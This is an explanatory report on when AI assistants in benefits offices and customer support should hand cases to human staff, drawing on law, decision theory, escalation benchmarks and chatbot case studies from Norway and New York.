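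Companies must deal with 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average". This wording mixes a percentage with an average and could allow some long waits if most are short. But the law puts the burden of proof on companies and requires regular outside audits of their figures. It covers large companies and basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, while banks and telecoms firms have their own rules. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and the consultancy KPMG (2026) notes that companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

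The law also names Spain's central administration among the bodies it covers, but the preamble limits this to cases where public bodies act as businesses and have customers. Buying a public transport ticket would qualify. Claiming a benefit such as income support almost certainly would not, so the requirement that electricity companies answer within three minutes would not apply to the state when it handles these claims.

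Some contact rules bind public offices. A Catalan law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bars public offices from ever requiring an appointment. In the United States, a 1998 tax reform act requires the Internal Revenue Service to offer callers, "in appropriate circumstances", the option of speaking to an employee during business hours. Neither rule guarantees a short wait or an official with power over the case.

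More recent American proposals have focused on companies. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued the rule by the time the Biden administration ended. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require businesses, but not county offices, to disclose their use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request.

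### Whether people ought to have a right to a human

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it in general. He limits his argument to decisions that are made often and have enough past data for a machine to learn from, and he includes welfare decisions in this group. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions that involve moral judgment.

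One objection to a right to a human decision concerns accuracy. Huq reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer mistakes overall than people on tasks both can do. If so, sending everyone to a less accurate human would lead to more wrong refusals.

Another possible reason for a right to a human decision is people's interest in taking part and being heard. Huq doubts that a human decision is necessarily more dignified, since it can mean a quick judgment by a powerful stranger who may dislike the applicant. Ana, who fears being accused of hiding income, might well prefer that a machine decide.

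Being able to supply missing facts is a stronger reason. Huq discusses Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that a general right to review would reduce errors. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding risk scores.

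An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone asks for a review. The reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong refusals but also reverses 10% of the right ones. That removes 70 errors and adds 90, raising the total from 100 to 120. If instead only 80 of the people wrongly refused and 200 of the others ask, the same reviewer removes 56 errors and adds 20, lowering the total from 100 to 64. So the value of a review depends heavily on who asks for it. In a later essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents successfully challenging low grades that their children deserved.

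The remaining grounds concern the quality of the state's reasoning and the effects on society. People may object that a machine judges them by what is true of similar people, but Huq replies that human officials sometimes lack individual evidence too. Human involvement might also restrain the state or guard against blind trust in software, but Huq thinks frequent audits would do that more reliably than appeals by scattered individuals. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. Tools could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common performance standards. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, supports a broader right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

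Huq's case against review is weaker for benefits than for bail or parole. Much of his evidence on overrides comes from predictions of reoffending, where the reviewer may have little information that the program lacked. People who claim benefits often know the decisive fact themselves. SNAP's rules exclude loans from income, so if Ana's relative had lent her the money, her explanation would change the result. This counters Huq's argument that new information rarely matters where the law fixes in advance which facts count. Huq also counts a wrongly granted benefit as a loss to someone needier, which can be true of housing assistance because its budget is limited, but not of SNAP, which pays everyone who qualifies.

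Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more fundamentally, arguing that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. Automation also gives more weight to whatever an agency can count, which changes the decision itself. A program can record the amount Ana received much more easily than her understanding with her relative about repaying it.

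Yet Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review a machine's output badly, which is close to Green's objection to human oversight. If they are right, a later review is a poor substitute for a human decision from the start. For benefits, though, the evidence is stronger for a right to review after a refusal, by someone who reads the file before seeing the machine's answer, than for a human decision in every case.

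Huq's argument is much weaker against a right to human contact. He suggests that wanting to deal with a person may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and for some people it may be. But for people who cannot use the website, or whose problem fits none of its categories, a conversation may be the only way to add a fact to their file.

### What people said they wanted

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) examines how members of the public react to different combinations of human and AI decision-making. In this "Wizard-of-Oz" study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk for official business while a person behind the scenes played the part of the machine. The researchers varied the stakes and how the work was divided between AI and officials. Renewing an identity document was a low-stakes task.

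The ratings showed no significant differences, according to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Balancing Automation and Discretion*. But in interviews, participants valued meaningful human involvement, a dialogue and a way to appeal. The study had only 43 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the ratings do not show that the public considers human involvement unimportant. The interviews also cannot show how common these wishes are, and people may readily endorse a way to appeal when a researcher asks about one.

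The interviews still fit with other evidence. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* draws on 21 interviews with people who had rented out their homes, about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. They wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A signature from an official they never met would not provide any of these. Conversation and appeal are closer to human contact and human review than to a human decision, so legislators who focus on who makes the decision may miss much of what people want.

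### The cost of providing people

Human help is expensive. If an agency with a fixed staff budget adds reviews or answers more calls, it has fewer people to process applications. Huq relies here on Judge Henry Friendly, who argued that at some point the cost of an extra safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit to individuals.

The US Supreme Court has required a hearing before the government stops some benefits but not others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required one before an agency could stop welfare payments, because people might otherwise have nothing to live on while they waited for a hearing. Recipients had to be allowed to speak for themselves, since many could not make their case well in writing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of error, the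 likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

That test suggests spending the money on reviewing refusals. Suppose a review takes $50 of staff time and a wrongful refusal would cost a household $200 a month for six months, or $1,200 in total. Reviews would then be worth their cost if one in 24 corrected a wrongful refusal, leaving aside any benefits that reviewers restored by mistake. Automation that can approve applications but not refuse them, like Canada's visa tools, could free some of the staff time needed for reviews.

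Removing human help also harms people in ways the agency's accounts may not show. Applicants spend longer on the phone, charities take on more casework, and some people lose benefits they were entitled to. An agency that rejects human contact as too expensive should count these harms, though they do not justify a three-minute answer for every call at any price.

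## When an assistant should hand over

A right to reach a person, such as the one Spanish electricity customers have, helps only those who ask. Many users of public services won't ask, because they don't know that staff are available or because they believe a wrong answer. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which conditions, called triggers, should start a handoff. Some triggers require a judgment about how the conversation is going, while others are fixed rules that apply even when it seems to be going well.

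### Judgments and fixed rules

The usual triggers for a handover that call for judgment are low confidence, repeated misunderstanding and distress. Confidence is low when the software estimates a substantial chance that its answer is wrong. Signs of misunderstanding include a user rephrasing the same question or the assistant repeating the same reply. Angry or frightened wording suggests distress. All three are matters of degree, so someone has to decide when the assistant should hand over.

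Fixed rules leave the assistant no such choice. If Ana asks for a human, the assistant may offer once to help, but it has to put her through if she insists. It also has to hand over when her question needs a decision. Even if it is 99% sure how the gift will affect her benefit, it can't rule on it, and Ana can't rely on its prediction or appeal against it, even if it is correct. Finally, it has to hand over when a deadline is close or someone's safety is at risk, for example when Ana has one day left for her interview or a caller says there is no food in the house, because the loss may be impossible to undo.

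A confidence score should not override these rules, because it comes from the same software whose failures the rules guard against. An assistant that has mistaken Ana's question for one about gift tax may still give its answer a high confidence score. When she rang on the ninth day and asked for a person, two fixed rules already applied, regardless of the assistant's confidence score for explaining the renewal rules.

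### Working out the threshold

For judgment triggers, an agency can compare the user's expected loss if the assistant keeps the case with the expected loss if it hands the case over. If the assistant's answer is wrong with probability p, and an error causes the user a loss of L, then the expected loss from keeping the case is pL.

Handing over puts the user in a queue. Waiting costs w, whatever happens next. With probability d the user gives up before anyone answers, and loses D. Otherwise they reach a member of staff, who is wrong with probability q and causes the same loss L. The assistant should hand over when:

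pL > w + dD + (1 − d)qL

In this invented example, the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and staff are wrong 5% of the time. An error costs $500, waiting costs $10 and giving up costs $200. The table compares a queue that 25% of callers abandon with one that 5% abandon.

| Expected cost to the user | d = 0.25 | d = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waiting | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Giving up | $50.00 | $10.00 |
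| Staff error | $18.75 | $23.75 |
| **Total if handed over** | **$78.75** | **$43.75** |
| **Total if the assistant answers** | **$50.00** | **$50.00** |

The assistant should answer when callers face the long queue and hand over when they face the short one. The two options are equally good when about 8.6% of callers give up. The assistant is the same in both columns, and staff are half as likely as it is to make a mistake, so the long queue alone makes the less reliable answer look like the better choice. Handing over is justified once the assistant's chance of error passes 8.75% with the short queue, but only above 15.75% with the long one.

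The advice is sound for a caller facing that queue today, since sending her into it would probably hurt her. But the calculation treats the queue as fixed, although the agency controls it. With better staffing, the same caller's expected loss would have been $43.75 instead of $50. An agency could run the formula for both its actual queue and the queue it is supposed to have, and count the difference as a cost of understaffing. Over 10,000 such cases, that cost would be $62,500.

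This is also why the formula must not decide cases covered by the fixed rules. If every caller gave up waiting, the formula would leave the case with the assistant unless the assistant was wrong more than 42% of the time. An agency that used it for requests for a human could stop honouring them by letting its phone service get worse. When a fixed rule applies and the queue is bad, the agency owes the caller another way to reach staff, such as a reserved line or a call back.

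Using one threshold for every topic would be a mistake because the loss from an error varies enormously. A wrong opening time costs a bus fare, while a wrong deadline can cost months of benefit. The formula also leaves out staff time. An agency could add it to the right-hand side, but it would then be weighing its own budget against a claimant's losses, and it should say so openly.

### Learning to defer

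Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies when a system should hand a case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on systems that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount c for declining, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c.

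Mozannar and Sontag replace the fixed penalty for handing over with one that depends on how likely a particular expert is to be right. Their system has a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A classifier with only a 70% chance of being right should still answer if the expert has a 60% chance. They train both parts together so that the classifier can specialise in cases the expert tends to get wrong.

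The comparison matters for public services because human help is sometimes poor. Staff at Canada's tax agency did badly in the auditors' test calls, so handing them a caller with a question about individual taxes might achieve little unless the agency first improved their training.

This version assumes that the expert is available. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, consider social networks, where software sends doubtful posts to human reviewers. Fixed thresholds work badly there because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the harm that the review is likely to prevent outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The formula above counts only one caller's wait and ignores the delay that each handoff adds for the callers behind.

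Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to a language model backed by a queue of experts. They prove that the best policy is to defer when the model's accuracy is below a threshold, and in their experiments the threshold falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer at all, which would leave Ana stranded, with her need unmet and nobody taking her case in time. They assume that experts are always right and that nobody leaves the queue, conditions more favourable than those in most benefit offices.

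Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews the question. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some type of question early on, it stops sending those questions to experts, and the error is never corrected. Their algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy and relaxes it as reviews come in. An agency could get similar protection by having staff check a random sample of the answers its assistant gave with high confidence.

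Such checks are needed because a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the experiments, a model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. This measure worked fairly well for mathematics but hardly at all for medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two small models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

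### Choosing the moment

In a conversation, an assistant also has to hand over at the right moment. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), written before language models were common in customer service, defined the task of "machine-human chatting handoff", in which software reads a customer's chat with a shop's bot and marks each message as normal or as a point where a human should take over. Experts labelled 7,500 chats from Taobao, an Alibaba shopping site. They marked a transfer point where a customer asked for a human, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes where either side repeated itself.

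Standard measures treat a transfer one message too early as a complete failure. Liu and colleagues instead gave partial credit, which shrinks with the distance from the nearest correct point. If the software transfers Δ messages away from it, the score is:

exp(−Δ² / [2T²(1 − λs)])

Here T is the tolerance, from 1 to 3 messages, and s is 1 for a late transfer and −1 for an early one. The setting λ, between −1 and 1, determines which kind of mistake is penalised more. At λ = 0, a transfer one message early scores 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95 for tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 messages respectively. A positive λ favours the customer by penalising late transfers more. For example, with λ = 0.5 and the strictest tolerance, a transfer one message late scores 0.37, while one that is a message early scores 0.72. A negative λ protects staff time by penalising early transfers more. At λ = 0 and the strictest tolerance,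 the researchers' own model averaged 73% on chats about clothing and 72% on chats about make-up, compared with 66% and 68% for the best earlier methods.

The measure averages over the transfers the software predicts, so software that finds one transfer point is not penalised for missing others. This weakness matters for public services. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer received a long, unhelpful reply about a promotion, later wrote that they didn't understand how to order, and finally asked whether any human was there. The experts had marked all three places as transfer points, but software that detected only the last would have received a perfect score.

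Alibaba later tried handoffs on the same site with a language-model agent, which handled routine chats while workers supervised. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment with 647 workers in August 2024. They matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers had handled from the start. The table shows how the agent's chats differed in repeat contacts within a week and customer ratings on a five-point scale.

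| What started the handoff | Chats | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software found the request was beyond the agent | 4,879 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 954 | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervising worker stepped in | 1,362 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 3,874 | No clear change | −0.86 |

Handoffs triggered by frustration usually came late in the chat. Workers who took over these chats sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention works better.

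The harm from late handoffs is probably smaller than the table indicates. The matching used the customer's first message and other facts known at the start, but the frustrated customers were in their group because their chats had gone badly, while the comparison chats included many that had gone well. Even so, distress alone is a poor trigger for a handoff, since the software can't detect it until the user is upset. A second failed attempt at the same question is an earlier sign and is easier to count.

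Distress is also hard to measure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that questions customers and directs them to the right team. More than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. At 90% on both measures, if 100 callers needed a person, the agent would miss 10 and transfer 10 others needlessly. But automated and human ratings of its conversations agreed only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, so an agency that used software to count distressed callers could get a very unreliable figure.

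### Tests of language-model agents

Developers can instruct a language model to hand over when it is unsure, but models interpret this instruction very differently. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, film recommendations and offensive comments. For each case, the model saw a statistic showing how reliable a prediction would be, made its prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

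The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. It was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models handed over so many cases that the estimate exceeded 100%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted the result. If an agency replaced one model with another, its handoffs could therefore double or fall sharply even if its policy stayed the same. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

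DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct this. They used a simpler version of the threshold, which assumes no queue and a human who is never wrong. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for asking a human, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B about these penalties raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason at length as well raised the share to 79%. Doing both raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

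Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation worked best. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no errors, even on a kind of decision the examples didn't cover. But each question stated how accurate the prediction would be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A benefits assistant rarely has such a figure for the question in front of it, so most of the difficulty remains.

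*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests a related skill by withholding information that an agent needs and measuring whether the agent notices. It describes agents that can ask questions but rarely do so at the right time. It also counts asking too many questions as a failure, since using an agent that asks fifty per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

Another approach adds a second program to watch the first. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a monitor that hands over when an agent repeats the same action, takes too long or faces a task that is too complex. These triggers are sensible, but the experiment provides little evidence about them. The success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6% with the monitor, or about 40 more successful runs, but the monitor handed over only three times in 517 runs, so something else must explain most of the improvement. Runs without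 the monitor also lasted about a hundredth of a millisecond on average, which is far too short for a language model to have done any work.

### Missed handoffs and false alarms

A healthcare test shows the trade-off between missing handoffs and making needless ones most clearly. For *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short cases, such as a patient's message about a wound or a call to a nurse. Some lacked an important fact, included two sources that disagreed, or revealed a warning sign only after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or pass the case to a human.

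The researchers told five models to look for such problems and warned them that missing a handoff was worse than making an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the handoffs they should have made. They often took a milder step instead, and one asked for clarification in 70% of the cases that needed a human. The warning sign often appeared in the models' written reasons. All five models were small, and the largest did best, so current leading models probably miss fewer handoffs. One author decided which cases needed a human, and no clinicians reviewed those decisions.

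A rule based only on the models' stated confidence brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues then added a simple controller that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information and danger. It reduced missed handoffs to between 12% and 24%. For one model, misses fell from 46 to 16 among the 100 cases that required a handoff, but false alarms rose from 4 to 38 among the 220 that did not. Total handoffs rose from 58 to 122.

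Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. The researchers counted a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, and on that basis the controller helped every model. But they assumed that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. In an office with no spare staff, twice as many handoffs would lengthen the queue and more callers would give up, including some who most needed a person. Staff could reduce the harm by dealing with obvious false alarms quickly. If they ignored a trigger altogether, the harm would again fall on the people it was meant to help.

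A pattern meant to detect a numb arm raised a false alarm on the words "pharmacy, lot number", because they contain "arm" and "numb". Other false alarms came from mentions of suicidal thoughts that the patient had had in the past or had denied having.

### SCOPE and the check on a handoff

An agency also needs to know whether its assistant follows the handoff policy. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into a short program. A small language model answers narrow questions, such as whether two messages make the same request, and ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict. Another model writes difficult examples to expose where the program departs from the policy.

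One of the four tests concerns handoffs in customer support. The policy requires a handoff once a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even if the wording changes. A message that adds new information does not count as a repeat. The program has to judge whether the assistant was right to hand over, or not to, in its final reply. Of the 286 test conversations, the assistant missed a required handoff in 69, made an unwarranted one in 70, and acted correctly in the rest.

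GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, judged 56% of the conversations correctly when given the policy directly, little better than guessing. With SCOPE it reached 82%, though a rival method reached 86%. The same SCOPE program scored 91% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered its questions. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% when given the policy directly and using extended reasoning. Running the program on an inexpensive model cost about one forty-sixth as much as using Gemini, which would make it affordable to check every conversation instead of a sample.

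Even a perfect score would show only that the assistant had followed the policy. Waiting for three repeats before handing over is slow, and Ana's call ended after her third request for a person. The test also counts any reply that connects the user with a human agent as a handoff. The transcript can't show whether anyone picked up, so an agency would have to check its phone records.

### People who cannot ask

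A fixed rule still depends on software to recognise when it applies. Zheng and colleagues reworded 30 phrases that their controller had detected every time, and it then detected none. They chose the new wording to avoid the controller's patterns, so it would not fail this completely with ordinary users. But a rule that matches "speak to an agent" could easily miss "is anyone there?" or "I need my worker". Language models recognise such variations much better than word lists do, but they may have very little information to use when opening messages are as short as many of those that the Norwegian chatbot Kommune-Kari received.

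The software may also mishear callers. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested 12 voice systems on 213 tasks, with software playing the callers. Accents and background noise lowered some scores by as much as 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems were also inconsistent. For the typical system, the share of tasks it completed accurately at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share it completed accurately every time. One successful test call is therefore weak evidence that the next call will succeed. The study did not specifically test requests for a human, but these requests pass through the same speech recognition as everything else a caller says.

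People who speak the official language poorly, have a speech impairment or are frightened are more likely to need help and less likely to ask for it in the words the designers expected. Some triggers don't depend on what the caller says, such as a key or button that always leads to staff. The assistant can also hand over after a long silence, after two failed attempts to find a case number, or when someone calls again from the same phone number within the hour. If it can't understand a caller, it should transfer the call rather than repeat the menu. These triggers will cause some false alarms, such as when a caller has gone to look for a letter. An agency can test the triggers by asking people from these groups to ring the line, seek help in their own words, and record whether they reached anyone.

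## What passes to the human, and what that human must be able to do

Once a trigger starts a handoff, the outcome depends on who takes the case, what they know about it and what they can do. If the assistant recognises Ana's request for a person on the ninth day but connects her to a worker who can't open her case or arrange her interview, she may still lose her benefit.

### When a handoff is complete

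A handoff is complete when it meets five conditions:

1. A person with access to the case and the power to act on it has accepted it.
2. That person has the information they need.
3. The user knows who has the case and by when that person will act.
4. Waiting will not cost the user a deadline.
5. The user has a way back if the transfer fails.

A staff member must accept the case, because nobody is specifically responsible for a case in a shared inbox. That person must be able to act on it but need not have full decision authority. With one day left, Ana most urgently needs someone who can interview her, and the ruling on the gift can come later. Staff can protect her deadline by interviewing her before it passes, or by recording that she asked in time, if the agency's rules count that as meeting the deadline. A direct number and a reference that reopens the same case could let her return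 after a dropped call without starting the menu again.

People also use "handoff" for arrangements that meet few of these conditions. A transfer connects the user directly with a member of staff, by phone or in the same chat, and can meet all five if the right person answers. In a referral, the assistant tells the user which office to contact and leaves the rest to them. In a callback, the agency promises to call later, so the user must be free to answer, and the deadline may keep running while they wait. A phone number on a screen is the most basic referral, since no information passes to the agency and nobody there knows that the user needs help.

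A referral may be enough for someone who can finish the task alone. UMMAYA's *Official Handoff* describes an assistant that stops when a task requires an identity check, a payment or a change to an official record. The user should then receive the official route, the work already prepared, the reason for stopping, a list of the documents or login needed, and a next step. The documentation calls an answer that only sends people to the official site "too thin". This kind of handoff would suit someone ordering a certificate, but it wouldn't be enough for Ana, who needs a member of staff to interview her by tomorrow.

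Software that checks handoffs may apply a looser standard. In the customer-support test that Mazza and Levi used, a reply counts as connecting the user with a human if it transfers them, creates a ticket for a specialist, promises that someone will contact them or links directly to a live chat. A phone number, email address or general support page does not count. The test rightly excludes these, but an agency could pass it with tickets that nobody reads. A stricter test would count a handoff only after a named worker had accepted the case.

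### The record that travels with Ana

Suppose Ana's call goes well. She asks for a person and turns down one offer of further help. The assistant then looks for a worker who can conduct renewal interviews, not just any free agent. Meanwhile, it reads her a short summary, corrects anything she disputes and asks permission to pass it on. The assistant stays on the call until Denise, an eligibility worker, accepts the case. Denise gives Ana a direct number in case the line drops, repeats the main points back to her and interviews her straight away. Before they finish, she tells Ana that she will decide by Friday whether the money counts.

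The record on Denise's screen might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Renewal case found by name and date of birth | **Assistant's guess** |
| Question | "Do I have to report the $200 my cousin gave me?" | Ana's words |
| Facts given | Received $200 in cash this month; has not had her interview | Ana, unchecked |
| Type of payment | One-off gift | **Assistant's guess** |
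| Answers received | How to book an interview; only an official can say whether the money counts | Copied from the call |
| Reason for handoff | Asked for a person; deadline is tomorrow | Agency's fixed rules |
| Deadline | Interview by 5 p.m. tomorrow | Ana, reading from her notice |
| Language needs | Spanish interpreter | **Assistant's guess** |
| Consent | Agreed to share this summary but not the recording | Ana's words |

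The source column shows Denise what she has to check. If the assistant has matched Ana to the wrong case, Denise could open a stranger's file and read out private details. If Ana has promised to repay her cousin, the money is a loan, so the word "gift" could lead to a wrong decision. If the assistant guessed Ana's language from her accent, Ana might wait for an interpreter she doesn't need when she is already short of time. Denise could settle each of these points with one question, but she is more likely to ask it if she can see that the entry is a guess.

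The assistant's earlier answers belong in the record because Denise may need to correct them. If the assistant had told Ana that small gifts don't count, Ana might not mention the money in her interview.

### Two designs for passing work to people

Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, have begun to write general rules for such records. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for the messages that people and programs exchange when they share work. The protocol, a version 0.2 draft from the company Brightbeam AI, treats each piece of work as a task and has separate events for assigning, accepting, declining and completing it. The software adds every valid event to a log that can only grow. In stricter versions, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so anyone checking the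 log can detect later tampering.

CHAP has optional modules, including one for handoffs, such as those between shifts. Another records abstention as a separate event, so that a deliberate "I should not decide this" doesn't look like a timeout. In Ana's case, the log could show that the assistant abstained from ruling on the money and that Denise accepted the task at ten past three. An ordinary call log might show only that the assistant had transferred a call.

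Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a book-length survey of how to build agents, concentrates on what the human should receive. The proposed package has five parts:

- the original request, word for word
- a summary of what the agent has done, what it tried without success and where things stand
- the reason for escalating, with evidence
- the agent's saved state, so that it can resume without starting again
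- suggested next steps, clearly labelled as suggestions

Roitman also distinguishes between agents that are stuck, unsure, or missing a necessary capability. A stuck agent may need a new approach, and an unsure one should check its assumptions. An agent that lacks a necessary capability should escalate immediately, because further attempts can't succeed. An assistant asked to rule on Ana's money is in the third situation.

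Neither design meets all five conditions. CHAP is better at establishing who accepted a case and when, but it deliberately leaves out a scheme for labelling statements as evidence, inference or assumption, so an agency would have to add its own. A CHAP task can carry a deadline, but each organisation decides what to do about it. In the paper's refund example, the customer's message is attached to the task, but the customer is not among the listed participants, who are a reviewer, an agent and the coordinating software. The agency's own system would therefore have to tell Ana who has her case.

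Roitman's package is closer to the record Denise needs, and its labelled suggestions follow the same principle as the marked guesses. It has no set place for a deadline, language needs or consent, because Roitman wrote it for agents in general. It also assumes that the agent will carry on after the human gives some guidance, whereas Denise has to keep Ana's case. In the book's running example, a system for managing blood glucose, a worrying recommendation goes first to another program, which decides whether to involve a clinician. Agent developers often call this exchange between programs a handoff, but under the five conditions no handover is complete until a person accepts it.

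CHAP also offers a "whisper" as an alternative to a full handoff. The agent asks a person one narrow question, with a time limit and a default answer if nobody replies. This could spare users a transfer when staff only need to confirm a detail. The choice of default is critical, though, because if the assistant asked whether anyone could interview Ana today and the default was no, a busy office would turn her away without anyone reading the question.

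Both designs lack evidence from public services. Shahid and colleagues report that two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, support all 39 of the protocol's operations and pass the same tests. This is good evidence that different systems can exchange these messages, but it doesn't show whether people get better help. Shahid and colleagues also acknowledge that CHAP can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

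### Someone who can act

New York State added live chat with staff to Wanda, the WIC food programme's virtual assistant, and found that the staff could do little more than the software. The nonprofit Code for America ran the pilot with the state health department and describes it in *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*. Wanda was to answer basic questions, such as whether someone might be eligible, and staff were to take the more complex ones.

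Nearly half of the people who used Wanda believed they were starting a WIC application. They wanted confirmation, next steps or a resolution. But New York runs WIC through local agencies, and the state-level staff on live chat had no access to the case systems, so they often had to refer people to a local agency. Someone who had already explained their problem to Wanda and then to a live agent might have to explain it a third time.

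The department and Code for America chose to improve Wanda's self-service options and the programme's website rather than invest in a wider live-chat service. This was a reasonable use of money, since a live agent who can only refer people elsewhere adds little to a chatbot that does the same. But better self-service does much less for a parent whose application is stuck and who still has to reach the local agency.

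The published account of the pilot gives too little evidence to judge live chat in general. It gives no count of chats or referrals, and it describes no trial in which live agents could open cases or pass chats to local staff. Code for America itself recommends connecting both chatbots and live agents to case systems where possible. Giving every agent full access would expose more private files to more people, but many requests don't require full access. An agent who could see whether an application had arrived and book an appointment at the local office could meet some of the needs of Wanda's users.

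### What the human reads

At Norway's welfare agency, NAV, human advisers could take over a chat from the chatbot, Frida, but they had to work out what had already happened in it. NAV launched Frida in the summer of 2018, and at peak demand it handled as many enquiries as 220 staff could have. About one enquiry in five went on to a human adviser. The rest ended with Frida, though this alone doesn't show that those users got what they needed.

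*Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (2022) reports on seven workshops and a series of interviews at NAV. Managers, IT staff and advisers took part in the workshops. The first three focused on defining the problem, and in the later ones the researchers asked advisers how they used Frida and what else it might do for them. Two of the four authors worked for NAV, which also funded the project. This gave the researchers unusually close access, but the study was meant to help NAV improve its service and was not an independent evaluation.

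An adviser said that after a transfer, the user usually gets an automatic message with the adviser's name and a request for a minute to read the earlier conversation. The adviser then skims the log for what the user asked, what Frida answered and where the misunderstanding seems to lie. One adviser wanted Frida to summarise the chat briefly so that staff wouldn't have to read the whole log. Advisers could have three chats open at once, so reading one log could delay two other people.

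The log didn't always contain the most important fact. One adviser said that Frida might have no information on whether someone asking about sickness benefit was an employee or an employer, although the answer could depend on it. Advisers found out by asking follow-up questions. A record with an empty field for this fact would have shown them what to ask, even though no summary could have supplied it.

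Advisers also consulted Frida during live chats to check the latest rules. This is convenient, but if Frida gave a user a wrong answer before the handoff and the adviser checks it with Frida, the adviser may repeat and endorse the mistake. Advisers need a separate source, such as the rule itself, to check the chatbot's answers.

Two master's theses examined the same service. Mygland and Schibbye (2021), in *Improving handovers between a public service chatbot and chat employees*, focused on how Frida and the contact-centre staff worked together. Øien (2022), in *Frida forstår ikke mine enkle spørsmål* ("Frida doesn't understand my simple questions"), took the user's side. Øien studied logs of troubled conversations that had ended with a transfer to a human, and added interviews, observation and a survey. The failures fell into six groups:

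- the user gave Frida no chance to answer, for example by asking for a human at once
- Frida did not understand the question
- Frida understood part of it but could not put together an answer
- Frida gave a wrong answer
- Frida gave an answer that was not enough
- Frida could not answer at all, for example because the question was about the user's own case

Øien traced these failures to Frida's software, the conditions it operated under and users' understanding of it. Some users mainly wanted someone to confirm that they had read a rule correctly. Others needed something done, including one who had deleted their bank account number and was missing a pension payment. Because Øien chose conversations that had gone wrong, the thesis can't show how common each failure was.

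The six groups would still make good entries under "reason for handoff", because each calls for a different response. After a wrong answer, the adviser has to correct something the user may already believe. After an insufficient one, a simple confirmation may be enough. A question about someone's own case requires an adviser who can open the file. If the record contains only the word "transferred", the adviser has to work out the reason from the log.

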